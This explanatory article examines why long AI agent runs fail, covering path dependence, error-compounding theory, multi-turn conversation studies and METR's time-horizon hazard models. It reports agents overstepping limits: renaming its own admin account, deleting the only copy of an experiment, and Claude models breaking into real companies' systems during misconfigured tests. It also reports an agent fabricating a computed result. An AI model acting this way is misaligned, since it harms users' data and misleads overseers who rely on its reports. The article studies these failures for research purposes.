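# Early mistakes and bad luck in long AI agent runs

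## Long agent runs and what can go wrong early in them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It runs commands, edits files, opens web pages and sends messages, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last one. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

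People now give agents tasks that take many rounds of the loop. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,500 attempts at programming, terminal and bioinformatics tasks. The programming and terminal attempts averaged around 30 rounds, and the longest in the collection reached 200. Some attempts last much longer. Anthropic has described security tests in which a single attempt took between 10 and 34 hours of active work. If something goes wrong in the first few minutes of an attempt like that, much of the later work may depend on it.

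### The loop and where it keeps its past

A run is one attempt at a task, from first action to last. Papers also call it a trajectory, rollout or episode. A run consists of steps, and in each step the model writes some reasoning, takes an action, and receives a result from the environment, which is everything the agent can act on. The result might be the contents of a file, an error message or a web page.

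The model only turns text into more text. A layer of ordinary software around it, the harness, assembles the text the model reads, runs the tools it calls, and decides when the run is over. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting and treats the harness as separate, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study from Villanova University, counts the harness as part of the agent. The distinction matters because a harness can fail by itself. In one public set of failed runs, the Villanova researchers repeatedly found that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating model and the harness had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The dataset's labels mostly attributed these failures to some other agent.

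The model retains nothing between steps. Before every action it rereads its context, which contains its instructions, the task, and the record of its reasoning, actions and results so far. When the record nears the limit of how much text the model can take in at once, the harness can have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. Some agents also keep notes in a file and read them back later. Both methods can lose information. Anthropic warns that summarising too aggressively drops details that only later turn out to matter. Wang and colleagues point to a worse possibility, a summary in which "not checked" has become "verified". This error is hard to notice because nothing is missing from the summary.

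The effects of earlier events in a run therefore persist both in the text the model rereads and in the environment, which includes the files, accounts, databases and inboxes the agent has altered. Editing the text does not undo changes to the environment. If an engineer cuts a wrong sentence out of the context, the model proceeds as though the sentence had never existed, but a file the agent deleted is still gone.

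### The "Alex Turner" run

One agent run shows how early mistakes and bad luck interact. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on office work in a simulated software firm, which has working websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. Language models play the staff. In one task, the agent must use the company chat to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server.

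Wang and colleagues examined the released log of one attempt at this task by Amazon's Nova Pro model. The agent had an administrator's login to the chat. Its second browser action opened the page for managing users, and seven actions later it had changed its own account's name and username to "Alex Turner". The staff directory now listed two people with that name. The agent guessed web addresses for the repository and the company wiki and ran two web searches, none of which worked. It then opened a direct message to a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote, "Hi Alex, could you please provide me with the repository URL".

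After that it waited. Each time the harness prompted it to continue, it replied that it was waiting for Alex Turner, and it did this 81 times. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied, no server running, and the account still under the wrong name. (The original paper mentions the episode in a few lines and has the agent renaming "another user"; the log shows that the account was its own.)

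Wang and colleagues place the origin of the failure at the rename because the agent chose to do it when it could have searched the directory instead. The false belief came later, when the agent messaged Mike Chen. A "belief" here is just a claim in the context that the model keeps acting on, in this case that it had asked Alex Turner. The model reread that claim, along with a growing number of its own repetitions of it, before each of the 81 waiting turns. Evidence against the claim was visible the whole time, since the directory showed a duplicate name and the header of the message window showed whom the agent was really writing to.

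Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, made a lasting change to anything outside the agent.

A process is path dependent when the chances of what comes next depend on what has already happened, and not only on how far along the process is. Wang and colleagues describe this with a hazard, the chance that a run fails at a given step if it has not failed before. The hazard at step *t* can be written λ<sub>t</sub>(*H*<sub>t−1</sub>), where *H*<sub>t−1</sub> is the run's history up to the previous step. Two runs of the same model on the same task may have different hazards at the same step purely because their histories differ. If a second copy of Nova Pro had sent the same question to the real Alex Turner, the two runs would be equally long at the next step and contain almost the same words, but the second would have far better prospects.

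Under this definition, earlier steps can help a run as well as harm it. A correct note or a test that passes early is also part of the run's history, and it may make later steps safer. Whether the harm outweighs the help has to be measured.

### Mistakes, faults and what nobody can undo

A mishap is an early event that puts a run off course, either through the agent's own mistake or through bad luck. Rahman and colleagues count a step as a mistake only if the agent committed itself to something (merely reading a file does not count), the choice was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. The second condition rules out hindsight, so an agent that follows the official installation instructions has made no mistake if they turn out to be out of date. The run's first mistake is the earliest step that meets all three conditions.

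Other mishaps are environment faults, which are broken or unexpected states that the agent did not cause, such as a missing file, a dead server or a misconfigured network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a serious case in which a misconfigured network left Claude models connected to the internet, although the test instructions stated that they had no access.

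Deciding which of the two categories a real run belongs to can take some care. Xu and colleagues say that the agent could not find the right person to ask and invented a shortcut, which would make the rename a response to an earlier problem. The log gives little support for this, since the agent was on the user-management page by its second browser action and had hardly any time to look for anyone. The Villanova reading, in which the rename is itself the first mistake, fits the order of events better. But the people who set up the task also had a part in it, since an agent with an ordinary login could not have opened the page where it did the damage.

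What happens next depends a good deal on whether anyone can reverse the change. Engineers can reset a test database or restore a deleted file from a backup, but they cannot unsend a message or recover a file that has no backup. Even a reversible change may stay in place. An administrator can rename an account in under a minute, but this agent had administrator rights for the rest of the run and never changed the name back.

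The distinction also limits an obvious remedy, which is to save the agent's state at intervals and return to an earlier save when a run goes wrong. Restoring this agent to the moment before it wrote to Mike Chen would erase the false belief but leave the renamed account in place. If the save predated the rename as well, the agent would find two Alex Turners in the directory and have no record of having created one of them. Wang and colleagues cite work in which this kind of mismatch led restored agents to repeat payments they had already made. Conventional software prevents this by attaching an identifier to each request so that the receiving service can discard duplicates. But an agent's model composes the request again from scratch, and the new version may differ enough that the service treats it as new.

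Recovery means completing the task properly despite an earlier mishap. An unsafe recovery is an agent's attempt to get past a mishap by doing something harmful, unauthorised or deceptive, whether or not the attempt works.

### What a pass-or-fail score leaves out

Evaluators mostly judge a run by how it ends. In TheAgentCompany, the main score is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint in the task and 0 otherwise, so the Alex Turner run gets 0. An agent that searched the directory properly, failed to find Alex, reported this and stopped would also get 0, though most employers would clearly prefer that agent.

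Xu and colleagues saw that all-or-nothing scoring was too coarse and added a second score with partial credit:

*S*<sub>partial</sub> = 0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × *S*<sub>full</sub>

Here *S*<sub>full</sub> is the all-or-nothing score. An agent that earns three points out of four gets 0.375, and one that earns all four gets 1. This is a better measure of progress, but it doesn't measure damage, because no term in the formula would drop if the agent renamed an account.

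Wang and colleagues distinguish three outcomes that a single score would combine. They define a task by a condition that the final state must meet, a list of things that must remain true throughout, a set of authorised actions, and a budget. Task completion concerns only the final state. Policy-compliant completion also requires that the agent took only authorised actions and disturbed nothing protected along the way. Safe termination means that the agent properly gave up or handed the problem to a person. The task in the Alex Turner run did not authorise changes to the user directory, so the run stopped being policy-compliant when the agent saved its new name, some 80 turns before it could have been called a failure on the usual test.

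Passing scores are a bigger worry than failing ones, because a failing score at least prompts someone to look at the run. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the disk filled up while an agent was building a software project, and the agent made room by clearing the largest directory it could find. The build succeeded and the benchmark counted the task as solved, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. Judged by the score alone, the agent had recovered perfectly from an ordinary problem. In another run with a passing score, the agent had made up a result it was supposed to compute.

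An evaluator also cannot tell from the length of a run what went wrong in it. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can stretch a task that needs twenty operations to eighty, so a long run may reflect either a hard task or an easy one that started badly.

Rahman and colleagues call the pass-or-fail verdict "a single bit", and one bit is less informative about a run the more steps the run has. Chen and colleagues found the same complaint throughout the literature they surveyed, on both training and evaluation, and report that researchers are turning to records of individual steps instead. Those records are laborious to make and require judgement. In the Rahman study, two people independently marked the first mistake in every run, a third settled disagreements, and the team discarded the few runs on which they still could not agree.

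### Two disputes

The Alex Turner run, in which an early error seems to have spoiled everything after it, is a single example that researchers picked because it was striking. People who study agents disagree about how typical the pattern is. Rahman and colleagues argue that errors compound because one wrong step makes the next more likely to be wrong, so that late in a run the agent is largely dealing with the effects of earlier mistakes. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued, from data on how success falls as tasks get longer, that the hazard rate (the chance of failing at a given point, if the agent hasn't failed already) stays roughly level through a task, and others hold that it declines. If damage were steadily accumulating, one would expect the rate to rise.

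The other disagreement is over whether to blame the environment or the model when an agent does harm after a mishap. The harm may be misfortune, meaning that the mishap misled an otherwise sound model and the environment needs fixing. Or the mishap may have revealed a disposition, a stable tendency of the model to act that way in similar situations. A disposition is a rate over many runs, so it can't be established from a single log. Nova Pro might rename itself in most attempts from the same starting point, or it might never do so again. Anthropic has taken both positions on the same events. In July 2026, after Claude models had broken into real companies' systems from the misconfigured tests, it judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, and that they had reasoned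 with a bias towards carrying on and had acted recklessly.

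## The view that early errors compound

In their survey, Chen and colleagues give accumulating error as one reason that models able to solve a hard problem in one go still fail at tasks lasting hours. In the simplest version of this idea, a task takes *n* steps, the agent must get every step right, and it gets each one right with probability *p*, so its chance of finishing is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. An agent that is right 99% of the time finishes a 10-step task about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To finish the 100-step task 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.9% of steps right.

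The formula assumes that steps are independent, so the chance of getting a step right is the same whatever happened earlier. It also assumes that the agent can't recover from a mistake, so a single wrong step ruins the run. Neither assumption holds exactly for real agents, and much of the dispute is about how inaccurate they are.

Errors in this formula accumulate but do not, strictly speaking, compound. An agent that has made no mistakes so far is as likely to make one at step 90 as at step 2, and the first mistake decides the outcome, so its effect on later steps is irrelevant. Rahman and colleagues' view that one wrong step makes the next more likely to be wrong therefore needs a further argument. A good one comes from work in 2010 on programs that learnt to play video games.

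### The argument from imitation learning

In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying a teacher's recorded choices. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) identified a problem with the standard theory, which assumes that a program meets the same kinds of situation in use as in training. But each action affects what the program sees next, so a program that acts differently from its teacher also ends up in different situations.

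One test case was a kart-racing game in which the program saw the screen and copied a human driver. A good driver spends most of the race near the middle of the track, so most of the examples come from there. If the program steers badly once and ends up on the grass, it has few examples of how to get back, so it is more likely to steer badly again.

The size of the problem takes only a few lines to derive. Take a run of *T* steps and charge 1 for every wrong step. Suppose that at each step, in the situations the teacher would have reached, the program errs with probability ε. Until its first mistake the program has acted as the teacher would, so it is still on familiar ground, and the chance that the first mistake falls at step *t* is at most ε. In the worst case the program is lost from then on and gets every remaining step wrong, which costs *T* − *t* + 1. Adding up over all the steps at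 which the first mistake could fall gives

expected cost ≤ ε × [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2 ≤ *T*²ε.

If the program got back on course straight after every mistake, the expected cost would be only *T*ε.

With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, a program that always recovers immediately takes 0.1 wrong steps per run on average. For a program that never recovers, the sum above gives an average of about 5, and the simpler bound *T*²ε gives 10. These wrong steps are concentrated in about 10% of the runs, which go wrong for about half their length, while the other 90% contain no mistakes. If the task doubles to 200 steps, the average number of wrong steps doubles to 0.2 with immediate recovery, but roughly quadruples to 20 without recovery.

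The bound is an upper limit, and a learner's error can stay far below it. It describes what can happen when training doesn't cover the situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several rounds of play, gradually handing control from the teacher to the learner. In a later method called DAgger, the teacher supplies the right action in states the learner reached by itself.

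### From video games to language models

A language model starts out as an imitation learner. In its first and largest phase of training, it learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in text that people wrote, based on the tokens before it. In use, it bases its predictions on tokens it produced itself. Suppose a model writing commentary on a chess game states that a player has captured the queen when no one has. Published commentaries rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model now has to continue a text unlike the ones it learnt from, and it may well go on as though the queen were gone.

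The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2024. In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) wrote *e* for the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers, and gave the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>. He called language models that generate text one token at a time "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Under this formula, if *e* is 0.001, the chance of a correct answer drops to one half at about 690 tokens, and halving the error rate only doubles that length.

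LeCun's formula is *p*<sup>*n*</sup> again, with tokens in place of steps. It treats errors as independent, so it leaves out the part of his wider argument about unfamiliar text, where the worry is that errors depend on one another. LeCun has acknowledged the assumption. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide that adds "assuming independence of errors". According to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, LeCun also called it a strong assumption in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, who asked in reply whether generation might correct itself as it goes.

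Fridman's question is the main objection. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable, particularly when a separate checker guides the model. A wrong token often does no lasting harm, because a model can write "that's not right" and start again, and an agent can run its code, see the test fail and fix the bug.

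Adding recovery to the formula greatly changes the result. Suppose an agent goes off course with probability *e* at each step and, once off course, gets back with probability *r* at each step. After many steps, its chance of being on course settles at *r*/(*r* + *e*). With *e* at 1% and *r* at 20%, that is about 95%. With no recovery, the chance is 37% at step 100 and still falling. Even if *r* is only 1%, the chance at step 100 is about 57%.

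People who think errors compound can answer that *r* may be small for the reason Ross and Bagnell gave. A record of good work contains few examples of recovering from mistakes, and finished text mostly leaves out the mistakes its author corrected. The model also has to notice its own mistakes, and the Alex Turner run shows how long a model can overlook the evidence. Some mistakes can't be undone. These reasons make a low *r* plausible, but *r* still needs to be measured.

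### Getting lost in conversation

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that supporters of this view have most reason to cite. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named it one of the year's outstanding papers. The models in the experiment only talked with a user who explained a task a bit at a time, and had no files to edit or tools to run.

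The researchers took about 600 instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. In one problem, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the numbers over several messages. Other tasks were to write Python code, database queries, commands to other software, captions for tables, or summaries of sets of documents.

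Fifteen models attempted each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original, a list of its pieces in a single message, and the same pieces spread over a conversation. The list form tested whether splitting the instructions had damaged them. Models scored 95% as well on the list as on the original, so the splitting did little damage. In conversation, their scores were on average 39% lower than on the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 97% to 44% on database queries. Scores dropped even though the scoring favoured conversations, where a model could answer several times and get credit for its best attempt.

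Laban and colleagues then separated two ways in which a model can get worse. A model's *aptitude* on an instruction is its 90th-percentile score over repeated attempts, or roughly its score on a good attempt. Its *unreliability* is the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. From the original instruction to the conversation, aptitude fell by only 16%, but unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. So the models could often still do the task, but their success depended heavily on how a particular conversation went.

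Some of that variation comes from randomness in how models choose words, which a setting called temperature controls. When GPT-4o had the whole instruction at once, lowering the temperature to its minimum reduced its unreliability from 18 points to 3. In conversation, its unreliability stayed at around 30, even when the simulated user's temperature was also at its minimum. The researchers attribute this to single-token differences in early turns, which can send two conversations in different directions.

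Models seem to go wrong early by answering before they have enough information. On the code and arithmetic tasks, Laban and colleagues found an average score of 31 in conversations where the model first proposed a full answer in the first fifth, and 64 where it waited until the last fifth. They attribute the gap to the model guessing at things the user hasn't mentioned yet and then building on those guesses. On most of the tasks where they measured length, final answers in conversation were 20–300% longer than answers to the complete instruction, as one would expect if models kept patching an old attempt. But the comparison between early and late answers is only a correlation, because the researchers did not make any model wait. The models may have waited longer on instructions that were easier for other reasons.

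A smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini is better evidence that the history itself does harm. After a failed conversation, the user told the model that its answers had been wrong, restated every piece as a list, and asked it to try once more. The same list had worked well as an opening message. On the four tasks with pass-or-fail scoring, GPT-4o scored 91% with the list alone, 59% in conversation, and 77% in conversation with the extra attempt. The gain from the extra attempt came from the 41% of conversations that had failed, so these averages imply that it solved roughly 43% of them. Without the failed conversation in its context, the model would have solved at least 78% of the same cases from the list, because it solves 91% overall and the successful conversations can account for at most 59 of those points.

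According to the paper's summary, models that take a wrong turn "get lost and do not recover". Given the 43%, "often do not recover" would be more accurate.

Another experiment in the paper fits less well with the view that damage builds up at every turn. Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with the whole instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight, so more than half of the increase came with the first split. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability stopped growing after three pieces. The researchers note that these instructions were more complex than most in their collection, which may have made the first increase unusually large. The type of task also mattered. Scores barely changed when models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, presumably because a bad translation of one sentence does little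 harm to the next.

### Retests and rival explanations

Newer models lose less accuracy, but the problem hasn't gone away. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* describes a retest by Laban's team in which the average drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 14 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16, while the much older GPT-4o lost 19 and the small model Qwen3-14B lost 22. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports a drop both with and without a system that fetches relevant documents.

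Li and colleagues also tested whether a model's own earlier replies cause the loss. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, but replaced every earlier model reply with the word "Acknowledged". If those replies were the main problem, scores should have recovered most of the loss, but they rose by an average of 2.7 points, compared with an average loss of about 19.

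That small average combines large gains and large losses. On pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 51% of failed conversations into successes and 15% of successful ones into failures. Scores for issuing commands to other software rose by 22 points, while scores for writing code fell by 13, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program is useful even when it has mistakes. A model's past output can therefore mislead it or help it. Much of the average loss seems to have some other cause, such as the difficulty of combining requirements scattered over several messages.

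The same team then changed one reply at a time in conversations that had failed although the model could do the task from the full instruction. In 48% of the pass-or-fail cases, there was at least one reply whose removal led to success. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers tried about six replies per conversation, and rerunning a model can change its answer without any edit. When they repeated 60 of the most influential edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. A stricter comparison on 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B found a real but modest effect of history, with editing a reply beating simply rerunning the rest of the conversation by about 8 points.

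Removing an early reply helped only slightly more than removing a late one (the correlation between position and benefit was −0.14). In two-thirds of the conversations that any edit improved, several different edits worked, so a single early reply did not usually decide the outcome.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, explain Laban's result differently. They argue that the cause is a gap between what the user means and what the model takes them to mean, rather than a lack of ability. This need not conflict with the idea that errors compound, since an early misunderstanding can persist. But it changes the remedy, because better communication at the start would prevent the problem.

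Training also helps. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used a model that could see the whole instruction to teach a copy of itself that received the instruction in pieces. The copies, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, reached 92–100% of their single-message performance. The method resembles Ross and Bagnell's proposal, since the learner practises in the situations where it used to go wrong. The result counts against LeCun's claim that only a major redesign could fix the problem, at least for conversations this short.

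It is uncertain how much of this applies to agents. Laban's simulated user rarely told a model that it had made a mistake, while agents get error messages and failed tests, which should make recovery easier. But an agent's mistake can also do damage that a bad chat answer does not, such as deleting a file.

### What the view predicts

If early errors compound, an agent should be more likely to get a step wrong after a wrong step than after a right one. Researchers can test this by comparing copies of the same model at the same point in the same task, with and without an earlier error in the context. Experiments on self-conditioning, a model's tendency to err more when it can see its own errors, take this approach. Counting errors in finished runs is not enough, because errors also cluster when a task is hard.

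If early errors compound, failures should also have early origins, but plain *p*<sup>*n*</sup> predicts something similar. An agent that gets 99% of steps right on a 100-step task will make its first mistake in the first half of the task in 62% of its failed runs, even if errors don't influence one another. Finding that most first mistakes come early would therefore not be enough to support the view. Stronger evidence would be a long stretch between the first mistake and the visible failure, filled with errors caused by the first one.

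If early errors compound, a run containing a mistake should succeed much less often than a fresh run of the same task. GPT-4o's extra attempts in conversation fit this prediction, succeeding 43% of the time, compared with at least 78% for fresh runs.

The decline in success on longer tasks is weaker evidence that early errors compound than it may seem. If the first mistake is always fatal, success falls as *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right and *n* is the number of steps, and the hazard rate stays level no matter how many errors follow. The hazard rate rises only if agents survive their early mistakes and become more likely to fail because of them.

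## The view that the risk of failure stays level or falls

The best-known data on how agents handle longer tasks show no rise in the hazard rate. They come from METR, a research nonprofit that gives the same tasks to agents and to skilled people. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR measures a task's length by how long people take to complete it, then fits a curve to each agent's success rate at different lengths. The length at which the curve passes 50% is the agent's *time horizon*. In March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes.

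A time horizon measures difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and can often write a program in one go.

### Ord's half-life

What could it mean for an agent to manage an eight-hour task but not a sixteen-hour one, if the longer task is just two of the shorter ones in a row? Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of human time. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive element decays:

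*S*(*t*) = 0.5<sup>*t*/*h*</sup>

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task of length *t*, and *h* is the agent's half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. Each half-life added to the task's length halves the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

This is the *p*<sup>*n*</sup> formula again, with *n* counting minutes instead of steps. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes", so a level risk of failure isn't especially encouraging.

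Ord's curve predicts that an agent's 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times its 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which is close enough given the noise. Ord claimed only that a level hazard was roughly right and was the simplest assumption to hold until someone found a systematic departure from it. The people METR had timed already looked like an exception. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A level hazard would have cut their success rate to about 6% on 12-hour tasks, but it was still above 20%.

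### Hamilton's reanalysis

Gus Hamilton looked for a departure by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)<sup>κ</sup>)

In this formula, λ is a length of time that stretches or shrinks the curve, and κ controls how the hazard changes over time. If κ is 1, the hazard is level and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second than it was in the first.

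Hamilton found κ significantly below 1 for every model. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted in February 2026, accepts the result and withdraws his claim that the hazard stays level. This result persuaded him where a better fit alone wouldn't have, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler curve it contains. The agents' κ values clustered around 0.6 and changed little as models improved. The improvement came from changes in λ, which lowered the hazard at all lengths together.

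The Weibull curve gives an agent's success rate as 0.5<sup>*x*</sup>, where *x* = (*t*/*h*)<sup>κ</sup>, *t* is the task's length and *h* is the agent's horizon. If an agent with a one-hour horizon attempts a four-hour task and κ = 0.6, *x* is 4<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 2.3, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time. Under a level hazard (κ = 1), *x* is 4 and it succeeds 6% of the time. Both curves pass through 50% at one hour, but the Weibull curve falls more steeply at first, so it is lower on tasks shorter than an hour. At 15 minutes it gives 74%, while the level hazard gives 84%.

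METR's own curve has a third shape. If its steepness is set to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two horizons, the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, which also implies a falling hazard. The three curves compare as follows for an agent with a one-hour horizon.

| Curve | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours | 8 hours | Longest task with 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
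| Level hazard | 99% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 94% | 74% | 50% | 20% | 9% | 3 seconds |
| METR's curve | 98% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 11% | 36 seconds |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve each fitted seven of the 14 models better, so the data give little reason to prefer either. The curves nearly agree on tasks of several hours, but in Hamilton's fits the 99% horizon was about twenty times shorter under the Weibull curve than under METR's. Ord leans towards the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he treats 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating one would take many more very short tasks, and a handful of broken tasks could cause more failures than a true failure rate of 1% would.

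Estimates of κ for individual models are also noisy. Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low, human-like κ because its 50% horizon was long while its 80% horizon was only average. But its estimated κ was similar to that of other agents, which he said puzzled him.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A falling hazard in METR's data can't show that agents make their mistakes early in a run and become more reliable if they get past that stage. The data record only whether each run passed or failed, not when it went wrong, so a run that failed a four-hour task may have failed in the first minute. The *t* in the formula is the length of the whole task, and the "fourth hour" on the curve comes from comparing four-hour tasks with three-hour tasks, which are different tasks.

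A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the overall hazard fall as tasks get longer, even if the hazard is level for each kind. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and that agents never recover from mistakes. Average success is then 73% at 15 minutes, 45% at one hour and 25% at four hours. A single level hazard that gave 45% at one hour would give only 4% at four hours. The overall hazard falls because the agent fails nearly all hard tasks longer than an hour or two, so beyond that length only the easy tasks can lower the average much further.

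Ord had pointed this out in a footnote in 2025, before Hamilton's work. The point weakens the evidence that changed Ord's mind. All the models attempted much the same tasks, so a mixture would push κ below 1 for every model, which is what Hamilton found.

The mixture can even hide compounding. If the two half-lives from the example stay the same but the hazard rises within each kind of task, with κ at 1.2, the averages become 74%, 45% and 25%, almost the same as before. Someone who saw only those averages would conclude that the risk falls with length, although it rises on every task in the set.

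METR's tasks do seem to be mixed in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of those tasks had been a coin flip, all six runs (METR's usual number) would have had the same result on about 3% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If an agent's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes people, and runs were otherwise independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. So whether an agent succeeds depends a great deal on which task it gets, even among tasks of the same length.

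People had a κ of about 0.37, lower than the agents'. With a one-hour horizon, they would succeed on 31% of four-hour tasks, compared with 20% for an agent with κ = 0.6. The lower κ could mean that people are better at catching their own errors, and Ord suggested something similar in 2025. But METR's human results also pool people of different ability, which bends the curve just as pooling tasks does. The gap therefore doesn't yet show that people recover better, though it is worth investigating.

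Human minutes are also a poor proxy for an agent's steps. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that took people longer were generally harder for AI systems, but between 2 and 30 minutes the estimated difficulty for AI barely changed. Read literally, this means an agent's risk of failing nearly vanishes after the second minute and returns after the thirtieth. No plausible account of how agents make mistakes would predict that, and the pattern more likely reflects which tasks METR happened to collect. A Weibull curve can't reproduce it anyway, because its hazard can't fall and then rise.

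A useful forecasting rule still holds. On tasks several times longer than its time horizon, an agent will probably succeed more often than Ord's half-life model implies, at least if the tasks resemble METR's. This doesn't show whether an agent is less likely to fail at its hundredth step than at its tenth.

### A result that seems to point the other way

A benchmark study from March 2026 reports that success falls faster than *p*<sup>*n*</sup> predicts, and concludes that errors reinforce one another. The researchers wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them into four groups by how long they thought a person would need. Ten open-weight models (downloadable by anyone) attempted each task three times under each of two harnesses, producing 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium,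 50.5% on long and 52.1% on very long ones.

The researchers treated medium tasks as twice the length of short ones and long tasks as four times. If the hazard is level, the success rate on medium tasks should be the short-task rate squared, and the rate on long tasks should be the short-task rate to the fourth power. In one of their examples, Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33% on long ones, but its actual rate was 22%. In the other, Mistral Nemo succeeded on 53.5% of short tasks, which predicts 29% on medium ones, but its actual rate was 12%.

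Those are two of the worst cases. In the study's full table, six of the ten models did worse on medium tasks than the same rule predicts, one of them barely, but eight did better on long tasks, some only slightly. Mistral Nemo was one of the eight, succeeding on 12% of long tasks against a prediction of 8%. All ten models beat the prediction on very long tasks, if those count as eight times the length of short ones. Averaged over the models, the rule predicts success rates of 62%, 46% and 29% for medium, long and very long tasks. Success therefore drops slightly faster than the rule predicts at first and then much more slowly. Over the whole range, this looks more like Hamilton's falling hazard than a refutation of it.

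The study also offers a formula to show that correlated errors make long tasks harder. It sets the covariance between failures at any two steps to ρε², where ε is the chance of failing a step and ρ is positive, and states that

Pr(all *T* steps succeed) ≤ exp(−ε*T* − ρε²*T*(*T* − 1)/2).

The sign of the second term is wrong. Take two steps, each with a 10% chance of failure, and let ρ = 1. The chance that both fail is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, so the chance that both succeed is 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.82. The formula gives a maximum of exp(−0.21), or about 0.811. Without correlation, the chance that both succeed would be 0.81, so correlation raises the chance of a perfect run, because more runs have no failures when failures cluster in the same runs.

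The formula also holds ε fixed, so it leaves out compounding, in which an early mistake would raise the chance of later ones.

The researchers also cite the share of runs that ended before the agent had finished the first subtask. Between short and very long tasks, this share rose from 1% to 25% for GLM-4.5 Air and from 2% to 11% for DeepSeek V3. They interpret the rise as a sign that errors lead to more errors. But a run that fails on its first subtask has had little time for mistakes to build up. A simpler explanation is that the longer tasks were harder from the start, so length is mixed with difficulty, as it is in METR's curve. The harness may have added to the effect by stopping runs that used too many steps or read too much text, since long tasks are more likely to reach those limits.

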